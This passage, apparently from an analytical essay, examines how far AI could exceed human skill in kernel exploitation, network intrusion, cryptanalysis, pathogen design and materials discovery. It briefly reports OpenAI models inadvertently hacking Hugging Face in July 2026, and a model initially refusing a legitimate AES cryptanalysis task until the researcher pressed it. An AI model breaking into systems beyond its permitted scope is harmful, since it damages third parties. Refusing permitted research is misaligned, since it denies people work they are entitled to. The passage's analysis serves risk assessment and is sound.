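| Flaws the agents used to leak information | 291 |
| Full-control attacks that also worked in a hardened contest setting | 21 |
| Information leaks that also worked there | 25 |

Igor Seletskiy, who runs the company CloudLinux, says in *AI eyes scanning for bugs create a worrisome Linux security trend* (Vaughan-Nichols, 2026) that one or two flaws of this type affecting several versions of Linux typically came to light each year. At that rate, 948 would take several centuries, although Seletskiy was probably counting only the flaws that caused widespread alarm. The hardened setting comes from a contest in which Google pays people to break a version of Linux with stronger protection and less exposed code. Contestants had demonstrated 26 full-control attacks there in 2026, so OpenAI's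 21 roughly matched their combined work for a year. Some of the contestants had probably used AI themselves.

Kovacs (2026), in *AI Agents Got Root on Linux via 948 Kernel Flaws*, puts the cost at about $1,280 per flaw. Contests have paid $20,000 to $70,000 for a comparable attack, 16 to 55 times as much. Prizes aren't directly comparable to costs because they also have to compensate people for failed attempts, but the gap is too large for that to explain all of it.

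### What the haul implies

A rough calculation suggests that these flaws were within human skill. The agents narrowed their search to 2.8 million lines, about 7% of the kernel. If a careful reviewer reads 200 lines an hour, one reading of that code would take 14,000 hours, or about eight working years. If an expert then needs a week to turn each flaw into a working attack, the 948 attacks would take about 20 more working years. The companies that depend on Linux could easily have paid for about 30 years of expert work, though we don't know how many of the flaws human reviewers would have noticed.

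Much of the AI's lead therefore probably comes from examining more code, since it was cheap enough to use on code that nobody had paid experts to examine closely. Greater skill also contributed. OpenAI reports that the agents devised new ways of exploiting flaws and that stronger models found more flaws. If only the price had improved, a weaker model with the same budget should have done equally well.

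The run found about 0.34 usable flaws per thousand lines of the code it searched. In the OpenBSD study, new code in any one version had at most 0.033 reported flaws per thousand lines, about a tenth as many. This comparison is only suggestive, because the two systems differ and OpenAI's agents chose the code most likely to contain flaws. But Ozment and Schechter warned that the densities they measured would rise as people reported more flaws.

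The number of flaws remaining in Linux is harder to estimate. If the other 93% of the kernel had flaws at the same rate, the total would be about 13,500. That is probably too high for the unsearched code, because the agents looked where flaws seemed most likely. But in one run, they probably also missed some flaws in the code they did search.

The number of remaining flaws can also be estimated from the overlap between separate searches. A third of the flaws OpenAI found were already under public discussion (Fadilpašić, 2026, *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel security issues*). If the public discoveries were an independent sample, they would make up about a third of all such flaws in the searched code. The true share is probably lower, because an easy flaw is likely to turn up in both searches. So a few months into a surge in AI-assisted reports, most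 of the usable flaws in a heavily studied part of Linux were probably still unknown to the public.

Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds Wonders If Linux's AI-Prompted Patch Flood Has Peaked* (2026) reports that Torvalds, who created Linux, suggested the worst may be over. If so, current tools may have found most of the flaws they can find, though stronger models could bring another wave. Developers also remove undiscovered flaws when they delete old code that few people use, and add flaws when they write new code.

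### Attacks with many steps

Finding a flaw is only part of breaking into an organisation. The UK AI Security Institute built a simulated company network in which an attacker has to complete 32 steps, from first exploring the network to controlling all of it. The institute estimated that a human expert would need about 20 hours. In results published in April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete all the steps. It did so in three of its ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16.

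This places the model near professional level on the exercise but gives little evidence of how far beyond that level an attacker could go. The human figure is an estimated time, not a result from people competing against the model. The network also had no active defenders, and the model was not penalised for actions that would normally set off an alarm. If all the steps were equally hard and any mistake ended the attempt, a success rate of three in ten would correspond to getting about 96% of steps right. Raising that to 99% would increase the success rate to about 72%.

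Models have become stronger since April. In September, Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reported that OpenAI's Astra model had reached the company's "critical" cybersecurity threshold. OpenAI planned to restrict the strongest of these abilities to trusted testers at first. Its 2025 safety framework reserved that level for models that could, for example, find and build working attacks on many well-protected real systems without human help. The rating is a judgment about danger rather than a score, and it includes no comparison with a team of hackers.

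In July 2026, OpenAI models inadvertently hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and OpenAI later said that it could have reacted sooner to prevent this, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The incident shows that AI agents can break into a real technology company, but one case isn't enough to estimate how often such attempts would work or to judge whether a skilled human team would have found it easy.

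### Finding flaws faster than people repair them

A newly discovered flaw remains dangerous until someone has confirmed it, written and released a patch, and installed the patch on every affected machine. Any of these steps can cause delays. In April, when Anthropic announced the flaws that Mythos Preview had found, more than 99% of them were still unpatched.

The average number of open cases in a backlog equals the rate at which new ones arrive multiplied by the average time each takes. If 50 flaws arrive a week and each takes eight weeks to repair, 400 are open at any moment. According to TechSpot, kernel security reports rose from two or three a week to between five and ten a day, an increase of roughly 14 to 28 times. To keep the backlog from growing, developers would have to handle each report that many times faster.

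AI can speed up some of this work. In 2025 the US defence research agency DARPA held the final of a contest for systems that find and repair flaws automatically. The organisers planted 70 flaws in real software. The seven finalists' systems together found 54 and repaired 43, taking 45 minutes on average to submit a repair. OpenAI's 2026 pipeline drafted a repair for each of the 948 flaws it found. Developers would take about six weeks to repair that many at the rate they repaired catalogued flaws in Linux 7.2. In one part of the Linux kernel, AI-written repairs have begun to outnumber bug reports, according to Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says that AI fixes drove most of the progress*.

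Installing repairs is slower and depends less on intelligence. Companies often run an older version of the kernel that a vendor maintains, so somebody has to adapt each repair to it. In *Vendor Kernels, Bugs and Stability*, Sahlberg, Maple and Allison (2024) found that a shrinking share of known repairs reached one widely used version as it aged, which made it less secure. Their employer, CIQ, sells support for a competing product, but the comparison relied on public code that others could check. Hospitals and factories may also have to shut down equipment to update it.

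Organisations take weeks to install even the most urgent patches. Verizon's 2024 report on data breaches found that, after patches were released, organisations took about 55 days to fix half of the flaws on a US government list of those known to be exploited. The security firm Mandiant estimated that attackers took an average of five days to start exploiting a flaw in 2023, down from 63 days in 2018 and 2019. If organisations installed patches at a steady rate with a half-life of 55 days, about 94% of machines would still be open to attack on the fifth day.

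An attacker can therefore do great damage with known flaws, so it matters less how much better attackers could become at finding new ones. In August 2026, more than 100 companies warned of a "limited window to strengthen cyber defenses" (Axios, *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning*, 2026). Some of them sell AI and security services and would profit if customers took the advice, but the repair figures support the warning. Genewein and colleagues expect that cheaper AI will lead both attackers and defenders to use much more of it.

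### What a proof of correctness guarantees

Defenders would not have to win this race if they could build software without flaws. Testing cannot show that a program has no flaws, because there are usually too many possible inputs to try. A formal proof of correctness covers every input. Engineers write a specification of exactly what the program may do, then prove that the program always obeys it, and a computer checks each step of the proof. If the specification forbids one user from reading another's memory, no attacker, however skilled, can find an input that makes the program allow it, as long as the proof's assumptions hold.

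The best-known example is seL4, an operating-system kernel of about 8,700 lines whose developers completed a proof in 2009. DARPA later had professional hackers attack an unmanned helicopter that used seL4. The hackers started with access to one part of the helicopter's computer system and could not break into the rest.

Such systems remain exposed where the assumptions behind their proofs fail. The original seL4 proof assumed that the hardware worked as described and that the compiler, which translates source code into machine instructions, made no mistakes. In 2018, researchers showed that many ordinary processors could leak secrets through differences in timing, even while running a program that met its specification. A proof also doesn't cover unverified software or a user who gives a password to a fraudster.

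In 2017 Pedro Fonseca and colleagues examined three systems with formally proved components and found 16 bugs. The bugs came from mistaken assumptions, mostly at the interface between verified and unverified software, and none was in the logic that the proofs covered. This is a good record for the proofs, but someone attacking the whole system would still have had bugs to exploit.

A specification may also be incomplete or wrong. Green (2026), in *Some notes about Anthropic's new results*, points out that the value of a proof depends on how the theorem is stated. For example, researchers published a proof in 2005 that part of the Wi-Fi security standard was sound, but in 2017 others found a serious weakness in it. The proof was correct, but its model left out the behaviour that caused the weakness.

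Software is far less secure in practice than proofs could in theory make it, because the proofs take so much work. The seL4 proof took about 20 person-years. If effort grew in proportion to length, proving the 40 million lines of the Linux kernel correct would take about 92,000 person-years. AI systems now write long, computer-checked proofs in mathematics, and similar progress with software could greatly reduce the labour verification requires. Defenders may therefore have as much room to improve as attackers, and perhaps more. However, someone would still have to decide what tens of millions of lines of code are supposed to do, and much of Linux has no specification precise enough for a proof.

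### Secrecy that no skill can break

In one narrow task, attackers have no headroom at all. Claude Shannon proved in the 1940s that a cipher called the one-time pad gives perfect secrecy, meaning that the encrypted message reveals nothing about the original except its length. The sender writes the message as *n* bits and adds a secret key of *n* random bits, one bit at a time, with 1 + 1 counting as 0. For any encrypted text *c* and any possible message *m*, exactly one key turns *m* into *c*. Every key is equally likely, so

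P(*c* | *m*) = 1/2^*n* for every message *m*, and therefore P(*m* | *c*) = P(*m*).

The second equation means that intercepting the ciphertext should not change what someone believes about the plaintext. If the plaintext has five letters, it could be "MARCH", "ABORT" or any other five letters, and no amount of computing can show which. This result does not depend on any conjecture.

The key for a one-time pad must be random, secret, as long as the message and never reused. Shannon proved that every perfectly secret cipher needs at least as many possible keys as possible messages, so no other design can avoid long keys. Two people who want to exchange a terabyte with perfect secrecy must first share a terabyte of key. Perfect secrecy also doesn't stop an attacker from stealing the key, reading the message on the recipient's screen or altering it in transit.

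Everyday encryption uses short keys instead, which are convenient but mean that it could fail. A 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, and trying them at a trillion a second would take about 10¹⁹ years. The cipher is safe only if no method is vastly faster than trying every key, and nobody has proved this for any cipher in common use. A general proof would settle whether P equals NP. Cryptographers rely on the fact that many experts have tried to find a faster method and failed, much as computer scientists relied on similar failures to support the Exponential Time Hypothesis until October 2026.

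### Weaknesses in the mathematics of encryption

Until 2026, the flaws that AI found in encryption were mostly programmers' mistakes. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports a flaw in the design of HAWK, a system for producing digital signatures, which show who sent a message and that nobody has changed it. Its designers, including researchers at Leiden University, meant it to resist quantum computers, and it was a candidate for a US standard. HAWK was still experimental, as Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) notes, and no deployed system used it.

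Claude Mythos Preview, working with one Anthropic researcher, found an attack that effectively halves HAWK's key strength. The work took about 60 hours and cost about $100,000. For the smallest version of HAWK, the expected number of steps needed to recover the secret key fell from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. Larger versions are still impractical to attack. To restore the intended security, the designers would have to double the key size, which would remove much of HAWK's appeal.

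Experts had reviewed HAWK for two years without finding this attack. The researcher who worked with the model had a background in theoretical computer science but did not specialise in this kind of cryptography, and mostly helped to manage the project. This is therefore a clear case of AI finding something the field had missed. But the reviewers started with about 40 candidates, and nobody knows how many hours they spent on HAWK. A small team of specialists working on it full time might also have found the weakness.

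Anthropic's second result concerns AES, one of the most heavily studied ciphers in the world. AES scrambles data in ten rounds, and cryptographers study weaker versions with fewer rounds to see how large its safety margin is. Mythos Preview made the best attack on a seven-round version 200 to 800 times faster. The attack is still impractical because it needs about 2¹⁰⁵ messages chosen by the attacker, and it does not affect the full cipher. The improvement was far smaller than for HAWK, as one would expect if decades of scrutiny had left less to find.

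The model at first declined to look for a better attack on AES, giving the reason that such a well-studied cipher had no easy ones left to find. It made progress only after the researcher told it to keep looking for something new. The model found the attack in a week, but two researchers then spent nearly a month checking it before they were confident that it was right.

In a joint statement on 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI said that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics, so they have always existed. According to the companies, the findings pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the official US post-quantum cryptography standards, which rely on different mathematics. The companies have restricted access to the findings and are not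 publishing their methods. They plan to move their own systems to the post-quantum standards in the first half of 2027, rather than several years later.

Three days earlier, the US National Security Agency had told operators of national security systems to speed up the same change. Matthew Prince, head of the internet company Cloudflare, said that the company had received a briefing and advised people to assume that the problem affects anything using RSA or elliptic curves (quoted in Tsai, 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*). Both methods date from the 1970s and 1980s and protect a large part of internet traffic. Cryptographers were already planning to replace them because a large quantum computer could break both.

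If Prince's advice is accurate, around four decades of expert study missed a weakness in some of the most important mathematics in computing. That is strong evidence of headroom, but the amount of headroom is secret. An attack could be a million times faster than the best earlier one and still take longer than the age of the universe. British officials said there was no immediate threat. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that researchers expect the attacks to improve, which may explain the urgency.

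Switching to new encryption methods protects only future messages. The NSA warned that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data in the hope of decrypting it later, and changing the encryption later does not protect the stored copies. Information that must stay secret for 20 years therefore needs encryption that can withstand what attackers will be able to do by then.

The replacement standards also rest on unproved assumptions. Otto concludes that organisations should judge their readiness by how fast they can change methods, not by their faith in any one of them. Green, a cryptographer quoted by Willison (2026), was fairly optimistic in July because the world is choosing new methods just as AI becomes able to test them, so the ones that survive should deserve more confidence. But Green allowed that AI might undermine all the hard problems cryptographers depend on, or that public-key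 cryptography might turn out to be impossible. In the second case, people could still encrypt messages with a secret key exchanged in advance, but two strangers could no longer agree on one over the open internet.

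## Pathogen design: what public assessments say and why the limit is poorly known

The public evidence about headroom is much weaker in biology than in cyber offence because nobody can safely test how dangerous a designed pathogen could be, whereas cryptographers can test an attack on a cipher without harming anyone. According to RAND's *Biosecurity governance across uncertain artificial intelligence futures*, which describes a 2025 workshop with about 25 experts, scientists and policymakers do not fully understand the "ceiling of harm" that advanced AI might enable in biology.

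How well people can design pathogens is uncertain too. Governments that ran biological weapons programmes, such as the Soviet Union, kept them secret. Terrorists and other non-state groups have attempted biological attacks with little success. CNAS (2024), a Washington think tank, attributed this to the inherent complexity of building and using such weapons. These failures show that the practical work is hard, but they don't show how good a design the best-equipped people could produce.

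### What natural diseases can show

The influenza pandemic of 1918 killed roughly 50 million people, so a pathogen can do at least that much harm without being designed. Natural diseases don't show the maximum possible harm, because evolution favours spread rather than harm. The variants of a pathogen that infect the most hosts become the most common, and the damage they do may help them, hinder them or make no difference. The absence of a worse pathogen in nature therefore doesn't show that one is impossible, although it may be, since a designer would have to work with the same biology.

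Virulence is the harm a pathogen does to its host, often measured by how many infected hosts die. Until the 1980s, the conventional wisdom was that parasites evolve to become harmless, because damaging the host seemed bad for the parasite. Visher, Evensen and colleagues (2021), in *The three Ts of virulence evolution during zoonotic emergence*, explain how the virulence trade-off hypothesis replaced this idea. The hypothesis starts from a standard formula for the number of new infections that one infected host causes in a population without immunity:

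*R*₀ = *βS*/(*μ* + *ν* + *γ*).

Here *β* is the transmission rate and *S* is the density of hosts that can catch the disease. The denominator is the rate at which infections end, through death from other causes (*μ*), death from the disease (*ν*) or recovery (*γ*). Under the hypothesis, *β* and *ν* rise together, because a pathogen that multiplies faster inside its host is more infectious and more damaging. A more virulent strain therefore infects more hosts per day, but for fewer days.

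A pathogen may spread most at intermediate virulence, as some invented figures illustrate. A mild strain that infects 0.2 people a day for ten days infects two people in total. A more virulent one that infects 0.5 a day for six days infects three, and a very virulent one that infects 0.6 a day for three days infects 1.8. The middle strain infects the most people because the gain in daily infections shrinks as virulence rises. If the gain did not shrink, the theory would not predict that intermediate virulence spreads best. *The virulence–transmission relationship in an obligate killer* notes that models usually assume this shrinking gain and that few experiments have tested it.

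Trade-offs are still the dominant framework in the field, according to the review *The adaptive evolution of virulence*. The first evidence came from myxoma virus, which Australia released in 1950 to control rabbits. The original strain killed nearly every rabbit it infected, but somewhat milder strains became more common within a few years. *Experimental evidence for stabilizing selection on virulence in a bacterial pathogen* found the same pattern in an emerging bacterial disease of wild birds, where strains of intermediate virulence spread best. But the textbook explanation did not fit, because the amount of bacteria in a bird had little or no direct effect on transmission.

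Researchers dispute how general the trade-off is. *The roles of environmental variation and parasite survival in virulence–transmission relationships* compiled 22 studies of one broad class of parasites and found no common relationship between virulence and transmission. Visher and colleagues report that, among diseases that have recently passed from animals to people, extremely virulent ones tend to spread less well, as the hypothesis predicts. Very mild ones have not shown the predicted disadvantage, perhaps because nobody notices a mild disease that infects a few people and dies out. Because a disease new to people has had no time to adapt to them, researchers can't tell how far its virulence is from the level at which it would spread best, or whether it will become more or less harmful.

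Even if the hypothesis holds for every natural disease, it would not be a hard limit on design, because it predicts what evolution will tend to favour over many generations, not what can exist. It does give some reason to doubt that a designer could choose spread and harm independently, since the link between them may come from the biology itself. The strength of that reason depends on the shape of the curve relating the two, which researchers have measured in only a few species.

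### How official assessments have changed since 2025

The most detailed public assessment of AI and biological design is *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025), from the National Academies, which advise the US government on science. Their committee asked how much AI tools trained on biological data add to what people can already do, and reached different conclusions for three kinds of design.

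| Design | The committee's conclusion in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Single molecules, such as toxins | AI tools can already design these, but the harm would probably be local and not an epidemic. |
| Changes to an existing pathogen | Tools may be able to model some very specific features. Too little data and the complexity of the biology limit them. |
| An entirely new virus | No available tool can design one, and the committee knew of no data that could train such a tool. |

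The committee drew firm conclusions about the tools of its day but avoided predicting what later ones could do. It recommended an "if-then" strategy, in which agencies track new data and new AI abilities and reassess the risk when either passes a threshold set in advance. It also identified physical production as a bottleneck, because AI tools do not necessarily make it easier to turn a design into an organism. Scarce data and slow laboratory work are practical limits that explain why tools could do little in 2025, but they are not evidence that little is possible.

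The committee's blanket conclusion about new viruses was the first to need revision. The second International AI Safety Report, which Yoshua Bengio and more than 100 other experts published in February 2026, described an AI model that had generated a heavily modified virus from scratch. That virus infects bacteria, not people. In August 2026 a Stanford team reported that it had used generative AI to design a synthetic virus. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) described this as the first time the technology had created an organism not seen in nature. However, the committee was concerned with viruses that could cause an epidemic, and success with a virus that infects bacteria is weak evidence about those, because people are far more complicated hosts.

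The Safety Report also covered general-purpose AI models, which by then matched or beat experts on many tests of relevant knowledge. Several companies had added safeguards because they could not rule out that their new models would help novices make weapons. But the report stated "substantial uncertainty" about how much this raised the risk, since an attacker would still need materials, equipment and laboratory skill.

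Assessments from later in 2026 differ less than their wording suggests. In July, the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *An Update to The Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026) made AI one of the commission's technology priorities. It concluded that AI "fundamentally transforms the biological threat landscape", partly because work that used to take years of specialised expertise now takes less time. In August, RAND published a plan for reducing the risk. Its lead author, Steph Guerra, said that "luckily most dangerous thresholds have not yet been crossed" (quoted in Owens, 2026, *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons*).

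The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026), updated in November, is the most cautious about what AI can do. It points out that AI-generated designs may not be viable, and that someone has to make and evaluate a design to learn whether it is useful beyond the model's predictions. This is compatible with the commission's conclusion, because AI can shorten the work and let more people attempt it even if many of its designs fail. Neither conclusion settles how much worse a designed disease could be than a natural one.

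The National Academies have not replaced their 2025 report on the benefits and risks of AI in biotechnology. *How the National Academies Are Informing Discussions of AI Progress and Safety* (Kearney, 2026) still referred readers to it in September 2026.

### Why tests reveal so little about the ceiling

Most published tests measure uplift, which is how much AI improves people's performance. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) gave novices biology questions and computer-based tasks. Some could use AI models and the rest had only the internet. AI raised average accuracy from about 5% to over 17% and brought novices close to or above expert level on many of the tests. On one test it made no significant difference.

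These are large gains for novices, but tests of this type use an answer key based on what experts already know. A system that understood the subject far better than any living scientist could score at most 100%, and would lose marks wherever it was right and the key was wrong. The Safety Report cites a 2025 model that outperformed 94% of experts at troubleshooting virology laboratory work, but that result has the same limitation.

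Knowledge tests may also exaggerate what novices can do in practice. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which 153 novices worked in a real laboratory. About 5% of those with AI and 7% of those without it completed the main series of tasks, though those with AI progressed faster on one of the tasks.

So few people succeeded that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. If AI had doubled the success rate from 6% to 12%, a trial of this size would have failed to detect it about three times in four. The models were also from mid-2025, and newer ones may help more. Even a larger trial with newer models would measure how much AI helps people, not how far human ability falls short of the limit.

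To measure how far human ability falls short of the limit, researchers would have to ask the best experts and the best AI systems for designs more dangerous than anything in nature, then build and test them. This would be indefensible, and the Biological Weapons Convention bans developing biological weapons. Researchers therefore use harmless substitutes, such as work with low-risk bacteria. A substitute can show that somebody has mastered a technique, but not how much harm a different organism would do.

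Some of the relevant findings are also secret. Governments classify studies of what other states can do, and companies and researchers withhold results that could help an attacker. They are right to do so, but the published results are therefore not a fair sample of what people know. According to the Safety Report, it is unclear whether existing evaluations overestimate or underestimate the risk.

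Progress in medicine gives indirect evidence about the limit. Owens reports that an AI model has designed proteins that bind to 14 chosen targets, an important step in developing drugs. This suggests that human designers could be improved on, at least in speed. It is a poor guide to pathogens, because a laboratory can safely measure binding in isolation, while an epidemic depends on how an organism, its hosts and their society interact.

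Public evidence is thinnest on the people most likely to go beyond existing knowledge. In September 2026 Anthropic disclosed five cases of people using its models in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. The Congressional Research Service notes that Anthropic described these people as "working scientists" and did not assert that they meant harm. Anthropic saw the cases as evidence of significant research with both peaceful and military uses, linked to governments it considers a concern. It did not see them as evidence of an imminent threat. Trials with novices cannot show how much AI helps scientists like these.

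### Known agents or unfamiliar ones

Many specialists worry less about new designs than about more people becoming able to use old ones. Bettelheim and Owens describe a survey of more than 100 national security experts, 70% of whom thought AI meaningfully increases the risk of someone developing a biological weapon or will do so within two to three years. The experts thought the main threat was that AI makes such work easier for less skilled people and states.

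If they are right, room for improvement in design matters little, because known agents are already dangerous enough and the practical work is the bottleneck. Panjabi (2026), in *I served as the White House's top biosecurity official*, agreed with Bill Gates that AI had crossed a line that year, but argued that the next threshold to watch is whether AI can carry a design into the physical world. Someone would still need synthesised DNA, equipment and a laboratory. Panjabi's claim that AI had crossed a line is hard to reconcile with Guerra's that most dangerous thresholds remain uncrossed, though they may have had different thresholds in mind.

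To illustrate the bottleneck argument, suppose that an attacker has a 50% chance of getting a workable design and a 2% chance of managing everything else. The overall chance of success is then 1%. Perfect design would raise it only to 2%, while increasing the chance of managing everything else to 20% would raise it to 10%.

But this calculation covers how likely an attack is to succeed, and room for improvement in design could also change how much harm a successful attack does. The bottleneck may not last either. The National Academies expected that better automated laboratories could ease it.

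The opposing view is that preparations based on past outbreaks would fail against an unfamiliar pathogen. *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism*, published in 2025 by CSIS, another Washington think tank, argues that fixed lists of threats will not be enough once new organisms are relatively easy to design. CSIS judged that this ability was "considerably beyond" the most advanced AI systems of the time, but might be closer than it seemed. *Deterrence by Resilience*, an August 2026 report from Harvard's Belfer Center, calls for defences against both known and novel threats.

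| Defence | If known agents are the main danger | If unfamiliar agents are the main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Tests for the agents on a list | Monitoring that reads all the genetic material in a sample, so that it can pick up something nobody has listed |
| Protective equipment | Stocks for the staff and outbreaks that planners can foresee | Larger stocks that people can use before anyone has identified the pathogen |
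| Vaccines and treatments | Stockpiles of products for particular agents | Prototype vaccines for groups of related viruses, and production that can switch quickly to a new target |

The usefulness of protective equipment depends least on who is right. A well-fitted respirator filters airborne particles whatever organism they carry, so it would help against either a designed pathogen or a familiar one. Broad monitoring is also useful either way, because natural outbreaks can be unfamiliar too. It costs more than testing for a short list of pathogens, and somebody has to decide which organisms in a sample deserve attention among the many harmless ones.

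The choice is harder for vaccines. A stockpiled vaccine is available on the first day but may not work against a pathogen it wasn't made for. An adaptable one takes time, most of it after the design is finished. In January 2020, Moderna and US government scientists settled on a design for a COVID-19 vaccine within about two days of the virus's genetic sequence becoming public. Western countries first authorised well-tested vaccines almost 11 months later, after trials and the start of large-scale manufacturing. Defenders therefore have a bottleneck of their own, and better AI design would remove little of the delay. The Belfer Center recommends that major hospitals keep staff and contracts for clinical trials ready in advance.

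Delay is one reason to try to prevent attacks as well as respond to them. *Exploring the Offense-Defense Balance of Biology*, a 2025 RAND study, concluded that biology currently favours the attacker, according to *Asymmetries in Biosecurity*. A US policy of November 2026 requires anyone who receives federal funding for life sciences to buy synthetic DNA, and the equipment for making it, from certified suppliers that check both the customer and the order. This can hinder an attacker at the physical step, whether or not AI produced the design. If CSIS is right about lists, however, checks that only look for known threats will become less useful as design improves.

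Governments can also prepare without knowing where the limit is. Guerra (2026), in *Newly created viruses are a warning*, called for layered defences before AI's abilities in this field become undeniable. Panjabi proposed agreeing in advance on observable warning signs and on the response to each. For example, if a person without advanced training used AI to solve experimental problems that used to require an expert's judgment, the response would be independent testing of AI models before release.

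Panjabi had used the same method in the White House in 2023, when H5N1 influenza infected a father and daughter in Cambodia and killed the daughter. Panjabi's team had already decided that sustained spread between people would be the signal to act. They compared nearby emergency rooms' records with records from earlier years, found no unusual rise and did not alert the president.

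## Materials and manufacturing: theoretical limits, living systems as evidence, and the dispute over molecular machines

Limits on materials are easier to study than limits on pathogens, because physicists can calculate how strong a perfect material would be and engineers can safely test how close real ones come. But accounts of AI catastrophe seldom depend on stronger materials alone. More often, they depend on an AI system being able to build machines molecule by molecule, or on automated factories being able to build more factories quickly. The quality of materials, the precision of manufacturing and the speed at which factories can multiply have different limits, and the kind of evidence differs for each.

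### Why real materials are weaker than perfect ones

The theoretical strength of a material is the pull per unit of area that would break a flawless piece of it. All the bonds across the break have to give way at once, and a common rule of thumb is that this takes about a tenth of the material's stiffness. Graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick, has a stiffness of about 1,000 gigapascals (GPa), so by this rule its strength should be about 100 GPa. In 2007 Fang Liu, Pingbing Ming and Ju Li calculated the strength in detail and got 110 to 121 GPa, depending on the direction of the pull. Researchers at Tsinghua University later came fairly close to that strength with carbon nanotubes, which are graphene sheets rolled into tubes.

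| Form of carbon | Strength |
|---|---|
| Flawless graphene, by calculation | 110 to 121 GPa |
| Small bundle of centimetre-long nanotubes, Tsinghua University, 2018 | just over 80 GPa |
| T1100G, a commercial carbon fibre from the company Toray | about 7 GPa |

The commercial fibre has about 6% of the calculated strength, which leaves room for a sixteenfold improvement. The best laboratory sample leaves room for less than a doubling. A finished aircraft part is weaker than the fibre because much of it is resin and the fibres run in several directions.

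Flaws cause most of the gap. In 1921 the British engineer Alan Griffith showed that a crack of depth *a* starts to spread when the stress reaches about

*σ* = √(2*Eγ*/π*a*),

where *E* is the stiffness and *γ* is the energy needed to create a unit area of new surface. For glass, *E* is about 70 GPa and *γ* about one joule per square metre. A crack a thousandth of a millimetre deep therefore limits the glass to about 0.2 GPa, when the theoretical strength is around 7 GPa. A crack 100 times deeper would reduce it by another factor of ten.

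Larger pieces of a material tend to be weaker because they have more places for a severe flaw. Griffith's glass rods, about a millimetre thick, broke at 0.17 GPa, while his finest fibres withstood 3.4 GPa, twenty times as much. Length has a similar effect. Suppose that one millimetre of fibre in every thousand contains a flaw too severe for the load. A one-millimetre sample will then hold 99.9% of the time, a one-metre fibre 37% of the time, and a ten-metre fibre only about once in 22,000 attempts. A strength record set with a tiny sample is therefore a poor guide to how strong a larger object can be made. Physics allows a flawless cable, but nobody knows how to make one, so the strongest cable anyone can make is far below the physical limit.

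Other properties leave much less room for improvement. Stiffness depends on the average bond rather than the worst flaw, and Mitsubishi Chemical already sells a carbon fibre with a stiffness of 935 GPa, more than 90% of graphene's. No amount of intelligence could make a carbon fibre much stiffer. Improving one property can also make another worse. Diamond is far stronger than steel, for example, but it shatters, and most engineers prefer beams that bend before they break.

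### New materials proposed by AI

Most AI work on materials aims to find new compounds rather than remove flaws from old ones. Chemists can readily use about 80 elements, which gives about 1.6 million combinations of four, even before counting different proportions or arrangements of the atoms. Chemists have tried only a small part of this range, but the untested compounds may not include any that are much better than the materials already in use.

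In 2023 Google DeepMind announced that its GNoME system had predicted 2.2 million new crystal structures, of which about 380,000 were stable. A crystal is considered stable here if calculations show that its atoms could not release energy by rearranging into other known compounds. DeepMind compared this catalogue of predictions to about 800 years of earlier discovery, and the review *Artificial Intelligence in Materials Science and Engineering* (2026) still repeated the comparison. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) recounts that Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri examined the catalogue and found little evidence of compounds that were new, credible and useful all at once.

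A team in Berkeley reported in the same year that its robotic A-Lab had made dozens of new compounds. The laboratory mixes powders, heats them and uses X-rays to identify the product. Critics argued that its software had misread many of the X-ray patterns and that some of the products were already known. In a correction published in 2026, the team upheld its conclusion for 36 of 40 reported successes and marked the other four as inconclusive. It also narrowed its claim of novelty to materials that were new to the system making the predictions, so chemists may already have known some of them. The correction still supports the claim that a robot can carry out most of this work.

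Novelty is hard to judge partly because real crystals are often less orderly than predicted ones. A program may predict a crystal in which two metals occupy separate, fixed positions, but in the furnace the metals may mix at random, and chemists may have described the random version decades ago. A similar dispute arose over MatterGen, a Microsoft system that generates structures with requested properties. Microsoft had one of MatterGen's proposed compounds made as a demonstration, but Juelsholt argued in a 2026 paper that the compound was already in the system's training data (cited in *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions*, 2026).

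The field has made progress since 2023, but its predictions remain unreliable. According to the *AI4X Roadmap* (2025), most generative models still produce physically impossible structures even after training on very large datasets. *Computed materials proposals depart from the structural memory of experimental discovery* (2026) found that proposed materials differ in structure from those experimenters have discovered. The programs may be exploring structures that people have missed or proposing materials that nobody can make, and researchers can only find out which by trying to synthesize them.

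Synthesizing a material doesn't show that it is useful either. A compound that conducts ions well may still make a poor battery if it reacts with the electrodes or wears out after a few charges. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* describes a robotic search for battery electrolytes in which the researchers measured conductivity and then ran tests in complete cells. A commercial product must also be cheap enough to make by the tonne. Researchers described the lithium cobalt oxide electrode in 1980, and Sony began selling batteries that used it in 1991.

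AI has already made some of the later steps faster. Peter Attia and colleagues looked for the least damaging of 224 ways to fast-charge a battery. Testing them all by charging and draining batteries until they failed would have taken more than 500 days. They finished in 16 days by training a program to predict a battery's lifetime from its first charges and to choose which method to test next.

Their program saved time by testing less, and GNoME and A-Lab propose and make compounds faster than people do. These are advantages in quantity, and none of these results is a material far better than the best existing one. The *AI4X Roadmap* describes a hope that combining AI with robotic laboratories could cut discovery time from years to days.

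### The dispute over molecular machines

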